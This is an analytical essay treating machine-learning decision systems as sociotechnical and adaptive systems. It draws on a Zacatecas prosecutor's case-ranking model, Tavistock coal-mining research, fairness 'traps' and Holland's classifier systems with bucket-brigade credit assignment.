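# Machine-learning pipelines as sociotechnical and adaptive systems: data, operators, institutions and governance analysed together

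## What a data product is and what the system claim says

Machine learning builds software from examples. A programmer gives a learning procedure many past cases with recorded outcomes instead of writing out a rule. The procedure fits a model, a mathematical object that turns the details of a new case into a prediction. Governments, hospitals and companies use these predictions to decide whom to inspect, treat or lend to. People are involved at every stage. Clerks enter the records, staff act on the predictions, managers decide what the predictions are for, and a court or regulator may object to the whole arrangement.

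Most testing leaves these people out. An engineer compares the model's predictions with recorded outcomes and reports how often they agree. In *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, De Unánue and Sobrino (2026) argue that the model is the wrong unit to study on its own, because it forms one complex adaptive system with the people who work with it and the institution around them. The American computer scientist John Holland, who did much to popularise the phrase, used it for systems of many interacting parts that change their own rules in response to one another.

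Both researchers also helped build a system for the prosecutor's office in the Mexican state of Zacatecas, and the system is simple enough to follow from start to finish.

### From a record to a decision and back

Since January 2014 the Zacatecas office has logged every investigation in an electronic case system. *Designing AI for Prosecutorial Governance* (Sobrino, Hernández and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2024 the system held more than 234,000 files, about 55,000 of which remained open from earlier years. In an average month the office opens 1,831 files, formally closes 746 and resolves 217 by alternative means such as settlement. If no file is counted as both closed and resolved, the number of open files grows by nearly 870 a month. GlobalMedia's *Zacatecas enfrenta rezago de 64 mil carpetas de investigación* gives a later figure of 64,202 files pending at the end of 2025.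 That figure comes from a national census with its own counting method, so it cannot be compared with the earlier 55,000 to calculate a growth rate.

When somebody reports a theft, the intake unit, which handles complaints and early closures, opens a file with the date, the place, the crime category and a short account of what happened. Staff then log each later step, such as a transfer, a search warrant or a referral to conciliation. They sometimes enter these steps in batches, so a date can be wrong by up to a week. Supervisors make weekly spot checks, and every quarter the technical staff compare the digital entries with the paper files.

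Software turns this log into features, the inputs of the model. Some describe the file, such as its age and the number of days since anything last happened to it. Others describe the office: the caseload of the prosecutor who holds the file, and the closure records of that prosecutor and the unit. The strongest single predictor was the number of times in the past year that a transfer between units had re-initiated the file, so the model's predictions depend heavily on how the office transfers files between units.

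Each past file also carries a label, the recorded answer that the model should reproduce. Here the label shows whether the file was "finalised" within six months. A file counts as finalised once it leaves the intake unit, either because prosecutors can do nothing more with it or because another unit takes it over. A theft case transferred to another unit therefore counts as finalised, just like one that ends in a settlement, although the victim would probably not consider the transferred case finished.

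The training data consist of past files with their features and labels. The method that did best was a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees into one score. Each tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions about the file. Every week the model scores all the open files in the intake unit, and staff receive a list of the top 300. The list doesn't change assignments, and staff don't have to act on it. Suppose the theft ranks 120th, and a prosecutor notices it, telephones the victim, sends the case to conciliation and logs what she did. Her entry adds a new record, and after six months the file also has a label. When the engineers next retrain the model, which means refitting it on the longer history, the training data will include the record of her call.

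The same scores can also help identify files that are too old to prosecute. Among the 1,000 files least likely to finish, about 319 on average had probably passed the legal time limit for prosecution. This estimate is rough because the database does not record the exact offence. It falls to about 110 on the strictest assumption and rises to about 650 on the loosest. Sobrino and colleagues intend the list for administrative review, with a person checking the law in each case.

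### What the score of 0.74 measures

A model can reproduce its training data well and still fail on new cases, so engineers evaluate it on test data, which the learning procedure has not seen. A common method is to shuffle all the records and set aside a random share for testing. This is a mistake for a weekly list of files, because the model would train on files from 2024 and then be tested on what happened in 2023. To avoid this, the team validated the model in time order. They chose a past date, trained the model only on what the office knew by then, and compared the resulting list with what happened next. They then repeated the process with later dates. De Unánue and Sobrino require validation in time order wherever somebody will act on the output.

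The measure itself is precision at k:

precision at k = (files among the k highest-ranked that finish within six months) ÷ k

With k set at 300, the random forest averaged 0.735 over the evaluation dates in 2023 and 2024, or about 220 files out of 300, and the score held up on newer data running to January 2025. A random draw of 300 open files scored 0.258, and a simple rule that ranked files by how often files for the same type of crime had finished in the past did no better, at 0.253. The team also tracked recall at k, the share of all files about to finish that made it onto the list. Neither measure depends on how the model ranks the thousands of files that nobody will have time to open. De Unánue and Sobrino consider the choice of k a political and institutional decision, because it determines how much staff time goes to which problem.

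Every number in that paragraph comes from records that already existed. Model-centred evaluation of this kind tests a model's outputs against recorded answers, apart from the setting where people use them. It shows how well a model predicts what the records would contain anyway, and it lets researchers compare methods fairly. *From Models to Systems*, a chapter of a textbook on building software with machine-learning components, links the dominance of this approach to how people teach and study machine learning. Courses explain how algorithms work or have students train accurate models on data they are given, while researchers compete to raise accuracy on shared benchmark datasets. Neither group spends much time on how the data was produced or how the predictions will be used. The chapter acknowledges that this narrow focus has an advantage, since it frees data scientists to work on the hard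 problem of fitting accurate models.

Convenience must have helped as well. In Zacatecas the team could compare several methods over many past dates without disturbing any prosecutors, whereas finding out whether the list does any good takes longer.

De Unánue and Sobrino insist that any such system should be compared with a baseline, meaning whatever the organisation does now. Zacatecas prosecutors were using neither the random draw nor the crime-type rule before, so by that standard the 0.74 has no baseline yet. Sobrino and colleagues designed a randomised trial that would supply one. Each week the model would pick the 600 files most likely to finish. Of these, 300 would be randomly assigned to priority review and the other 300 would go through the usual workflow. After six weeks each group would have about 1,800 files, and the team would follow them all for six months to see whether more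 of the prioritised files finish, or finish sooner. The trial could overstate the gain, because prosecutors' hours are limited and they may take time from the other files to review the prioritised ones, which would widen the gap between the groups.

The status of the trial is unclear. The study describes it as planned in one place and ongoing in another, and the abstract of a February 2026 working-paper version, by Sobrino, De Unánue and colleagues, still describes it as a future trial. No results had appeared by early December 2026. Meanwhile, the office has expanded its work with the technology. Fuentes (2026), in *De identificar un caso a la "antigua" a detectar hasta a 25*, describes a second model from the same university, fitted to about ten years of the office's data, which uses some 2,500 variables to identify women at high risk of renewed violence. The office can receive up to 500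 new files in a week, 55 to 65 of them in the gender unit, and until now staff have decided which to treat as urgent based on their experience and the time they had.

### The second thesis and its limits

The second of De Unánue and Sobrino's thirteen theses holds that the data product "is a complex adaptive system that coevolves with the system it models". Here, "data product" means the process of training a model, deploying it, monitoring it and retraining it. Two things coevolve when each changes in response to changes in the other. A few lines later, De Unánue and Sobrino make a wider claim, that the entire data product, with its human operators, institutional context and governance structures, "constitutes a single complex adaptive system".

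Many engineering teams already manage training, deployment, monitoring and retraining together as one automated pipeline. *From Models to Systems* still counts this as a model-centred view, because the pipeline begins with requirements for a model and ends with a running service. Under the wider formal definition in De Unánue and Sobrino's paper, a data product is the model together with its stored features, the logic that produces its labels, the software that deploys and monitors it, the retraining schedule, and the human operators and institutional structures that act on its output. In Zacatecas, this includes the clerk who logs entries late and the supervisor who checks up on the clerk.

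The wide definition creates its own difficulty. The Zacatecas model predicts how fast the office moves its files, and the definition counts the people who move them as part of the data product. The data product and "the system it models" are then largely the same people, so it is hard to see how one could coevolve with the other. The wording works better when the model's target is outside the office, as with the households in a Mexican social programme that De Unánue and Sobrino give as an illustration. Their sentence about a single system avoids the problem and is the better one to test.

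The theses are also limited to decision support in institutions, in areas such as government, public health, criminal justice, logistics and resource allocation. They exclude models of protein structure, the classification of astronomical objects and materials science, where the output does not feed back into the thing under study and shuffled test data may be adequate. Within their scope, the theses are supposed to "apply necessarily" wherever machine learning informs decisions that affect people and institutions. That is a very strong claim for a paper that acknowledges it lacks empirical grounding and names case studies as the most important work still to do.

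### Three claims of rising strength

Much of the argument's appeal comes from running together three claims that need different evidence.

The weakest claim, which might be called the context claim, is that a model's value depends on where and how people use it. To support it, a researcher has to show that greater accuracy does not always bring better results, or that the same tool does well in one setting and badly in another. There is plenty of such evidence. When the Zacatecas team applied its method to a neighbouring unit, which handles cases without a known suspect, precision dropped substantially, to not much above that of the crime-type rule. Few of that unit's cases finish soon, whatever anyone does. *From Models to Systems* describes experiments at the hotel site Booking.com in which more accurate models of travellers' preferences did not reliably raise sales, and sometimes lowered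 them. The company's staff suspected that customers found the suggestions creepy.

Field experiments in public offices give the most direct evidence, because they measure the work itself. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Cermeno Leon and Ferreira, 2026) found that when an algorithm replaced managers in assigning cases to staff in Peru, timely completion was about 5 percentage points lower than the control group's 40%. The managers had been giving complex cases to experienced analysts, and the algorithm ended that practice. Testing the algorithm alone would not have revealed the managers' habit, whether the algorithm was a learned model or a fixed rule. Context can also work in an algorithm's favour. *Helping workers get justice*, published by J-PAL, a research network that promotes evidence-based policy, reports that in Mexico City's labour court, case information from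 an algorithm built on 5,000 past cases made mediation and settlement more efficient.

A stronger claim, the feedback claim, is that deploying a model changes the data on which its owners will later retrain it. Theorists study this as performative prediction. The feedback could run in opposite directions in the two Zacatecas models. If a file finishes because the list drew attention to it, the prediction looks correct in the record. If a woman on the other list receives protection and nobody attacks her again, her listing looks like a false alarm, and a model retrained on that record may rank women like her lower. Establishing the claim takes records from comparable cases in which staff never saw the prediction, because a new law or a new chief prosecutor would also shift before-and-after figures. It also takes a check that retraining on the affected records yields a different model from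 retraining on the unaffected ones. The Zacatecas trial would provide the comparison records as a by-product. De Unánue and Sobrino give the social programme and a clinic's system for keeping HIV patients in care as examples of this feedback, but they do not measure the size of its effect in either.

The system claim goes further than the feedback claim. In a complex adaptive system, several parts revise their rules because of what the others do. A thermostat doesn't qualify, because it changes the temperature it measures but its rule stays the same. In Zacatecas, prosecutors might discover that logging more activity moves a file up the list, and start doing so. Managers might see closures rise and set a higher target. The engineers might then drop the features that had become unreliable, and the prosecutors might adjust again. None of this is on record in Zacatecas, but it would leave traces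 in access logs, targets and versions of the code. A researcher who followed the office for a few years could see whether each change was a response to an earlier one or merely came after it. The researcher would also have to show that treating everything as one system explains something that a model with a single feedback loop does not. If the prosecutors keep reading the list in the same way and the managers keep the same targets, the feedback claim is enough.

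## How the organisation of work shapes what a machine delivers, from coal mines to data pipelines

The context claim is older than machine learning. By 1951, researchers at the Tavistock Institute, a London centre for the study of groups and organisations, had applied a version of it to coal-cutting machinery. They later measured what two teams achieved with the same machines under different working arrangements. Nobody has yet made a similar comparison for the Zacatecas list.

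### Miners and machinery as one system

In the late 1940s, productivity in Britain's newly nationalised coal mines was not keeping pace with mechanisation, men were leaving for factory jobs, and those who stayed missed about a fifth of their shifts. Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, recalls how his colleague Ken Bamforth, a former miner, went back to his old colliery in South Yorkshire, which had the same troubles as the rest of the industry except in a new seam, the Haighmoor. There, small groups of men were swapping jobs and shifts among themselves with hardly any supervision. They were seldom absent, had few accidents and produced a lot of coal.

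Before mechanisation, a small group of miners took charge of the whole job of getting the coal out. Mechanisation brought longwall mining, in which machines work along a single face 80 yards or more long. A longwall needs dozens of men on successive shifts, so managers gave each man one task and relied on supervisors to coordinate them. On the shorter Haighmoor faces, the men took back the coordination and said they had revived an old custom. Trist and Bamforth called this responsible autonomy, meaning that a team is responsible for a complete piece of work and decides for itself who does what.

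Their 1951 paper launched sociotechnical studies, but its subject is the conventional longwall. The regional coal board, which was trying to tighten managers' control, stopped the research on the Haighmoor groups, objected to any mention of them in the paper, and maintained that such groups could never run a longwall. A few years later the Tavistock team found such groups running longwalls in County Durham.

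Trist concluded that researchers should study the men and the machinery as one unit, a sociotechnical system, because each depends on the other to get the work done. *Humanizing work in the digital age* (Guest, Knox and Warhurst, 2022) places this idea between the older schools of scientific management, which put machines before people, and human relations, which put people first.

Joint optimisation is the design rule that goes with Trist's view: choose the organisation of work and the technology together. Suppose output depends on both:

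output = f(technology, organisation)

According to Trist, engineers of the period chose the technology, accepted whatever organisation it seemed to require, and left others to compensate workers for the harm with better pay and conditions. This procedure is safe only if the same machine would be best however the work was organised. If a machine that looks second-best under the present rota would be the best under a different one, the engineers will never find out.

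To show that a machine's effect on output depends on how work is organised, a researcher needs to test at least two machines and two ways of working in all four combinations. The Tavistock Institute's main comparison kept the machinery the same and varied only the organisation. It therefore tests the simpler idea that the same equipment can deliver very different amounts of coal when work is organised differently.

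### Two coal faces with the same cutting technology

In *Alternative Work Organizations*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues compared two longwalls at neighbouring pits in the same seam. Both ran a daily cycle of three shifts. Cuttermen undercut the coal with electrical machines, and other men cleared the cut, drilled the coal and brought it down with explosives. Fillers then shovelled it on to a conveyor and propped the roof. Next, pullers moved the conveyor and the steel supports forward while stonemen enlarged the tunnels. Each group started with the face as the previous one had left it.

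On the conventional face, the men belonged to 14 groups, each with one main task and its own pay note, the account from which the group drew its earnings. On the composite face, the whole team shared one pay note equally, and the men rotated between tasks and shifts.

| Measure | Conventional face | Composite face |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 38 | 41 |
| Pay notes | 14 | 1 |
| Items in the price list for settling pay | 170 | 7 |
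| Face time spent on work outside the cycle | 32% | at most 0.5% |
| Cycles behind schedule after the filling shift | 69% | 5% |
| Weeks without a lost cut | 12 | 65 |
| Absence, as a share of possible shifts | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Tons of coal per man per shift | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| Share of estimated potential, before adjusting for haulage | 67% | 95% |
| Share of estimated potential, after adjusting for haulage | 78% | 95% |

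The team itself caused most of the time lost on the conventional face. Of the 32% lost, the researchers judged 7 percentage points unavoidable. They called the other 25 made work, meaning extra labour that one group creates for the next. Cuttermen were paid by the yard and didn't mind leaving coal for the fillers to dig out. Fillers were paid by the ton and gave little thought to how the pullers would cope with their props. Fillers also left an average of 11% of the coal behind, which the pullers had to clear before they could start. The extra work was paid, so nobody objected to it and no group had a reason to stop causing it.

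The managers did not know that anything was wrong. They had recommended the seam to the researchers as a normal, well-established operation, and over the years they had come to accept its output as natural. When they saw the results, they first dismissed them as a special case because several of the faces were nearly worked out. Months later, the team visited some newer faces and found that the fillers were still leaving coal behind. De Unánue and Sobrino expect a similar reaction from offices that have to describe their current practice before a model can be compared with it. They write that many organisations resist because the baseline is often embarrassing once it is made visible.

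It is harder to say how much of the gap is due to the organisation of work. The composite face had 26 inches of coal to the conventional face's 21, but it also had more stone, and problems with hauling coal away interrupted work more often at the conventional face. The researchers therefore compared each face with its own estimated potential, which was 4.5 tons per man per shift for the conventional face and 5.6 for the composite one. This gives the adjusted percentages in the table, 78 and 95, rather than the more dramatic 67. The composite team's lead is 51% in raw tonnage but only about 22% after the adjustment. Trist and colleagues argue that the full adjustment is too generous to the conventional face, because managers kept taking men off haulage repairs to rescue faces that had fallen behind, so some of the poor haulage was a result of the conventional organisation.

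The composite men also differed in two other ways. They had chosen their own teammates, and their pay scheme had changed along with their jobs. The study compared only one face of each kind, and the researchers claim to have established only the direction of the effect, not its size.

The same study also compared two composite teams that worked side by side in one pit with the same equipment, haulage and shared pay. In one team the men mostly kept to a single job, much as on a conventional face, and in the other they rotated freely. The rotating team's output came 2 to 3 percentage points closer to the estimated maximum, a difference of 20 to 30 tons a week. When the seam deteriorated and the work got heavier, one-day absences doubled in the first team and barely changed in the second. The difference in output was therefore small when pay was the same, but these two teams were also more alike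 in their organisation than the first pair, so pay does not necessarily account for the rest of the 22%.

### Pay, autonomy or harder work

Kelly (1979), a critic of the tradition, argued in *Job redesign* that for all but a minority of workers, performance improved after a redesign because of pay, control, better methods and the elimination of jobs, and that interesting work and autonomy had little to do with it. In his view, these changes hurt workers because they had to work harder and some lost their jobs. He tested his explanation and the classical theories against published and new cases and found that his explained more, though he acknowledged shortcomings in its concepts and methods.

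Parts of the coal study fit Kelly's account well. Up to 42% of a composite miner's possible earnings depended on output. The plan was for the two composite teams to produce half the pit's coal with a fifth of its face workers, and one of the three officials in charge of the shifts was no longer needed. Near the end the fillers were handling 17.5 tons per man per shift, and their bonus covered the coal but not the stone mixed in with it. The lower absence is harder to explain by pressure alone, although a shared bonus may give men a reason to turn up.

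The pay system partly caused the made work, so pay and organisation are not really rival explanations. But a manager deciding what to copy still needs to know the effect of each. Separating them would require studying single-task groups on a shared pay note, or rotating teams on separate ones, and the study includes neither.

Beekun pooled 17 studies in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Sociotechnical Interventions* (1989). Productivity rose more where the work groups were fully autonomous, where pay also went up, and where the site was outside the United States. The result on pay partly supports Kelly. Projects that also changed the technology had smaller gains in productivity and smaller falls in "escape behavior" such as absence, which fits poorly with joint optimisation. This may be because new machinery reduces output while people learn to use it, and 17 studies are not many for separating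 several influences. The gains also varied with a project's length in a way that counts against the common suspicion that workers were only responding temporarily to the researchers' attention.

An earlier American review supports this. Guest and colleagues report that Pasmore and colleagues reviewed 134 interventions in 1982. About 53% set up autonomous groups, but only 16% changed the technology, and those seemed to be the least successful. Guest and colleagues suggest this was because the social scientists who ran the projects knew more about groups than about machines. Data scientists have the opposite training and tend to improve the model without changing how the office works. Neither approach amounts to joint optimisation of the work and the technology. The case-assignment experiment in Peru shows what can go wrong when a tool replaces a useful habit that nobody built into it.

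Later reviews of job redesign disagree about whether it improves performance. According to Guest and colleagues, Kelly found in 1992 that workers with more control were more satisfied, but he saw no convincing evidence that they performed better. Knight and Parker found good evidence in 2021 that they did. Morgeson and colleagues list three studies of team-based work with positive results, three with mixed results and one with negative results, and suspect that some organisations adopted teams they did not need. The evidence suggests that how work is organised can change what a given technology delivers, sometimes by a lot, but that no single form of organisation reliably improves it.

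### Made work in a data pipeline

Case files in Zacatecas pass from group to group, as the coal face did. Sobrino and colleagues describe an office with three tiers. The first is the intake unit. The second takes cases with a known suspect and looks for quick outcomes, such as a conditional suspension. The third prepares complex or sensitive cases for trial. A separate unit arranges settlements.

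A hurried transfer counts as "finalised" just as a proper settlement does. Paying cuttermen by the yard had the same defect, because it measured one group's task and ignored what the next group found. There is no report of Zacatecas prosecutors passing files on early to improve their numbers. A researcher could check for this by counting how often the receiving unit has to repeat an interview or send a file back.

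*Data Science and Digital Systems* (Lawrence, 2019) describes something close to made work in companies that use machine learning. Data scientists tend to tell Lawrence that they spend 80% of their time acquiring and cleaning data, a figure he calls anecdotal. Much of this cleaning is duplicated, because managers don't recognise its value and each team repairs the data for its own purposes. Lawrence proposes cleaning data "at *output* not at *input*", so that whoever produces it leaves it fit for others to use. The composite miners did much the same when they squared off the face and cleared it for the next shift. In Zacatecas, the missing detail about offences creates work for whoever has to check the oldest files by hand.

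Some errors create no visible work because a later part of the pipeline compensates for them, as Lawrence points out linked components tend to do. Suppose clerks always log a step a week late and the model learns to allow for the delay. If a supervisor then persuades them to log it on time, the predictions may get worse even though the data has improved. One way to avoid this is end-to-end training, in which engineers fit all the components together to improve the final result. This amounts to joint optimisation for software alone, and Lawrence warns that it makes the system harder to take apart, interpret and perhaps adapt.

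Software engineers use "technical debt" to mean the extra work that convenient shortcuts create later. De Unánue and Sobrino summarise 2015 work by Sculley and colleagues that traced this debt in machine-learning systems to several sources. These include hidden feedback loops, dependence on data from elsewhere, and "undeclared consumers", which are programs that use a model's output without its owners' knowledge. De Unánue and Sobrino dislike the metaphor because a debt can be paid off, and they regard these entanglements as a permanent part of applied machine learning.

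The coal figures suggest that both sides are partly right. Reorganisation could remove most of the wasted time on the conventional face, but the researchers thought that some of it was unavoidable. It should be possible to divide the problems in a pipeline in a similar way. A company can eliminate duplicated cleaning, but the effect of a prosecutor's actions on later records lasts as long as the list has any influence, so removing that effect would make the list pointless.

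The comparison with coal mining is limited in several ways. Trist and colleagues restrict their conclusion to teams whose members can exchange tasks, and the composite miners could do most of one another's jobs. Rotation is seldom possible in a pipeline, because few clerks can refit a random forest and a data scientist can't question a witness, though a shared target might be. The miners also saw the results of careless work within a shift or two and knew who was responsible, whereas a clerk's wrong date in a case file may do no harm until months later, to an engineer the clerk has never met. This makes it much harder in a pipeline than at a coal face to work out which earlier step caused a late failure, a problem Holland called credit assignment.

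Supervisors in the mine bargained over made work item by item, so it showed up in the accounts, whereas data cleaning often has no budget line. But once somebody has cleaned a table, ten teams can use it with little extra work, while every new stretch of coal face needs clearing again. People may also behave differently once they know about a score, whereas predictions about coal don't change where it is.

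### Five traps in drawing the boundary

Research on fair machine learning got the word "sociotechnical" from a different source, Science and Technology Studies, which examines how social groups and technology affect each other. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) take the term from that field in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. They want computer scientists to reconsider where they draw the line around what they are testing, whereas the Tavistock researchers wanted to redesign jobs.

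Programmers learn to practise abstraction, which means treating software as a black box with inputs and outputs and ignoring everything else. Selbst and colleagues argue that this does not work for fairness, because fairness is a property of a court or an employer's hiring process, not of the software it uses. They describe five traps that researchers can fall into when they overlook this.

Their main example is software that scores defendants before trial. The designer might guarantee that, with certain thresholds, racial disparities will stay below some limit. In most places, though, the score is only a recommendation to a judge. If she follows it for some defendants and overrides it for others, the guarantee may no longer hold. Leaving her out of the analysis is the framing trap, the closest of the five to what happened in the mine, where testing the cutting machine alone would have missed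 the pullers clearing up after the fillers.

The portability trap is the assumption that a tool that suits one court will suit another. Selbst and colleagues cite the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich's study of French light bulbs and generators that failed in West Africa. The engineers had not considered how villagers might share a generator or pay for electricity. De Unánue and Sobrino go further and call a deployed model "not transferable". They grant that large pre-trained models carry general features of language and images between settings, but insist that each organisation still has to rebuild everything around the model. Their claim looks too strong as a general rule. An organisation can measure how well a model transfers, as the Zacatecas team did with a neighbouring unit.

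The formalism trap is to reduce fairness to a formula. Journalists at ProPublica called the COMPAS risk score unfair because its error rates differed between groups, while its maker, Northpointe, called it fair because it was equally accurate for each group. No one can choose between these definitions by mathematics alone. In law, the reason for a decision matters as well as its result. Firing someone because of race is illegal, even where firing the same person for another reason would be lawful.

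A new tool can also change the behaviour and values of the people around it, and designers who fail to expect this fall into the ripple effect trap. When two similar hospitals introduced CT scanners, radiologists and technicians used the machines in an existing struggle over who could run them and interpret the results. The solutionism trap is assuming that the answer must be technology. Selbst and colleagues would address this trap first. Before anyone builds a risk score, they would compare it with other policies, such as a presumption of release for people charged with nonviolent crimes.

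Selbst and colleagues draw their warnings from individual cases and do not measure how often designers fall into the traps or how much harm follows, so their argument for a wider boundary rests on examples. They accept that a boundary around everybody and everything would destroy the benefits of abstraction, and they recommend only that it include at least one technical element and one social one. For Zacatecas, that could mean testing the model together with the way prosecutors read the list, which is far less than the single system that De Unánue and Sobrino have in mind.

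*Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary* (2020) is closer to their position because it uses the theory of complex adaptive systems to bring society inside the boundary. It acknowledges that theorists have no agreed list of the kinds of parts such a system contains. Two careful analysts could therefore draw different boundaries around the same prosecutor's office, and the theory would not show which was right.

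### Emery's restriction

In 1959, Fred Emery, an Australian researcher who worked with Trist, reserved the word "sociotechnical" for operative institutions, which depend directly on equipment and materials for what they produce. He excluded regulative institutions, whose purpose is to uphold or change a society's norms or the power of its interest groups, even if they use technology. Trist adds that some institutions are both, such as hospitals, or a prison that runs an electronic surveillance system alongside a therapeutic community.

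A prosecutor's office is another mixed case. Getting new files through intake is operative work, but deciding which offences to pursue is regulation. The courts and legislators around the office are mostly regulative, and De Unánue and Sobrino include "governance structures" in their single system. The Tavistock results lend little support to including governance in the same system. Trist and colleagues could judge which organisation fitted the coal face better because they had an agreed task, completing the cycle every day. A court that stops a prosecutor from using a list may be protecting defendants' rights, while the prosecutor wants to clear the backlog. Joint optimisation offers no way to choose between those aims.

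Trist went beyond Emery's limit. He wanted to study whole organisations and societies as well as work groups, and his own projects gave him good reason to. In the East Midlands, autonomous groups were mining successfully until the union negotiated special pay for the men who operated new equipment. That divided the groups, and within a year or two the conventional system was back. At an American mine, men outside an experimental section resented its higher pay, and the workforce narrowly voted against extending the scheme. Guest and colleagues report on four weaving mills in India where group working had raised the quality and quantity of output. By 1970 it had survived intact in one mill, decayed in two and disappeared from the fourth. Trist suspected that unconscious envy of the innovators lay behind some of the setbacks. A union leader in Ahmedabad, where the mills stood, told him that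 other owners had never adopted the method because they did not want to share power.

In these cases, people outside the work group decided how long a successful arrangement would last, so an explanation is incomplete without them. That alone does not mean they formed a complex adaptive system with the miners and weavers, because they would also have had to keep revising their own rules in response to what the groups did. In Durham they hardly responded at all. The National Coal Board did not dispute the results but had other priorities, chiefly closing uneconomic pits. The local miners' association sent the report to the union's national executive, and the Tavistock received no reply.

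## How Holland explained adaptation, and how far a data product fits

In Durham the coal board and the union left their own rules unchanged. Holland spent his career studying what it takes for the parts of a system to revise their rules and find out which revisions helped. His *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* (1992, first published in 1975) applied a single formal framework to genetics, economics, game-playing and the central nervous system. De Unánue and Sobrino take their notion of coevolution from a later book, *Hidden Order* (1995). How well their label fits depends on how much of Holland's theory applies to an office of people and one random forest.

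### Four features and a program that has them

In *Studying Complex Adaptive Systems*, Holland (2006) names four features that complex adaptive systems share. The first is parallelism, in which many agents send and receive signals at the same time. The second is conditional action, in which an agent follows if-then rules, with a signal as the "if". The third is modularity, in which groups of rules work together as routines that the agent can recombine when it meets something new. The fourth is adaptation, in which agents change over time, mostly in ways that improve their performance.

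Adaptation involves two problems. One is credit assignment. A chess player learns at the end of the game whether she has won, but not which of her early moves made the win possible. The other is rule discovery, or finding replacements for rules that don't work. Holland thought random replacements were hopeless for the same reason that inserting random instructions doesn't improve a computer program.

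Holland's classifier system, introduced in 1976, is a program that addresses both problems. Each agent is a list of rules, and each rule has a condition and a signal to send when the condition holds. Signals are strings of ones and zeros. Conditions use the same digits plus #, which matches either. Suppose an office codes each file with three digits, using 1 for yes and 0 for no, to record whether it concerns a theft, whether there is a known suspect, and whether anyone has worked on it this month. The condition 1#0 then matches every theft file that nobody has worked on this month, with or without a known suspect.

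Some signals come from the outside world, through what Holland calls detectors, and some of the agent's own signals trigger actions there. At each step the program compares every rule with the current list of signals and clears the list, and the rules whose conditions are met compete to post new signals. Several can win at once, so the agent can respond by combining a few general rules instead of needing a special rule for every situation.

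The competition is an auction. Each rule has a strength, a number that stands for its past usefulness, and the size of its bid depends on that number. Bull (2014), in *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems*, gives the standard formula:

bid = β × specificity × strength

Here β is a constant between 0 and 1, and specificity is the share of positions in the condition that are not #, so 1#0 has a specificity of two thirds. A specific rule can outbid a general rule of equal strength, so an agent can keep a general rule for ordinary cases and separate rules for the exceptions.

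### Passing credit back along a chain

Holland called his method of credit assignment the bucket brigade, after the lines of people who pass buckets of water towards a fire. When a rule wins, the program deducts its bid and credits it to the rules whose signals it responded to. The winner recovers the amount only if other rules respond to its signal or its action earns a reward from outside.

Take a chain of three rules that each start with a strength of 100, and leave specificity out. In every round each rule bids a tenth of its strength and pays the rule before it. The first rule responds to a signal from outside, so its payment goes to no other rule. The last rule earns 50 each time the chain succeeds. In each round:

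new strength = old strength − own bid + income

In round one, every rule bids 10. The last rule receives 50, while the other two receive 10 each. In round two, the last rule raises its bid to 14, so the middle rule gains 4. In round three, the middle rule raises its bid to 10.4, and credit finally reaches the first rule as a gain of 0.4.

| | First rule | Middle rule | Last rule |
|---|---|---|---|
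| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| After round 1 | 100 | 100 | 140 |
| After round 2 | 100 | 104 | 176 |
| After round 3 | 100.4 | 111.2 | 208.4 |

If the chain kept succeeding, all three strengths would approach 500, where every rule bids 50 and passes on exactly what it receives. The last rule gets halfway there in round 7, the middle rule in round 17 and the first rule in round 27, so each extra step in a chain adds about ten rounds. The method is slow, but every transaction is local, and the program never has to search back through a long sequence of events. An earlier system that Holland built with Judith Reitman in 1978 instead listed, according to Bull, every rule that had acted since the last reward, and adjusted them all when the next reward came.

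By the same arithmetic, if the middle rule's payments did not reach the first rule, the first rule would lose a tenth of its strength each round and be down to 72.9 after three. This would happen even though the chain succeeded every time and could not have started without the first rule.

### New rules and the cost of trying them

Credit assignment can only sort the rules an agent already has. To produce new ones, Holland used a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on breeding. The program takes two strong rules, cuts both at the same place and swaps the ends. For example, cutting the conditions 1#0#1 and 10#10 after the second position gives 1##10 and 100#1. The offspring then replace weak rules. Holland reasoned that strong rules contain useful fragments, which he called building blocks, and that recombining them is more promising than writing rules from scratch.

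When an agent tries a new rule, it gives up the chance to use its best existing one. Holland modelled this trade-off between exploration and exploitation as a slot machine with two arms whose odds are unknown. According to Forrest and Mitchell (2016), both former doctoral students of his, Holland found that the number of pulls on the arm that looks better should grow slightly faster than exponentially with the number of pulls on the other. The player soon favours one arm heavily but still tries the other occasionally, since the early results may have been luck.

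By this standard, the weekly list in Zacatecas is all exploitation. It shows the 300 files that look most likely to finish and gives staff no reason to telephone the victim in a low-ranked case. Staff still handle unlisted files in the usual way, so the office learns how those turn out, but it learns little about what extra attention would do for them. The planned trial would add some exploration by choosing at random which of the top 600 files get priority, but it would not include files ranked below those.

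Holland also thought that every adaptive agent has an internal model, meaning whatever it uses to predict what will happen next. Forrest and Mitchell give the example of a bacterium that swims up a chemical gradient. Its model is tacit and took generations to evolve. People can learn explicit models within a lifetime. The random forest counts as an internal model of how files move through the office, and so does a prosecutor's hunch about which victims will agree to settle. Once the list arrives, the office has two models of the same files, and their predictions may differ.

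### The prosecutor's office in Holland's terms

Sobrino and colleagues don't describe the Zacatecas office in this vocabulary, but their account contains a candidate for most of its elements.

| Holland's element | Closest match in Zacatecas | Quality of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Prosecutors, investigators, clerks, supervisors, engineers and the model | Good for the people; the model changes only when engineers refit it |
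| Signals | Log entries, transfers between units, the weekly list | Good, except that log entries last for years |
| If-then rules | Habits such as telephoning the victim when a file is near the top | Plausible, but mostly unwritten |
| Payoff | A file "finalised" within six months | Clear for the model, uncertain for staff |
| Strength | How well a habit has worked before | No direct record |
| Credit assignment | Weekly spot checks and quarterly audits | Weak |
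| Rule discovery | Directives, refitting, staff trying things out | Mostly from above, as far as anyone has recorded |
| Modules | The intake unit and the other specialised units | Present, but managers designed them |

The payoff is harder to define than the table suggests. Engineers fit the model to one label, whereas a prosecutor may care about a lighter caseload, a fair result for the victim or the opinion of her superior. Holland's theory allows for different payoffs, since each of his agents has its own needs to meet. But because payoffs differ, staff may adapt in ways that the label doesn't measure.

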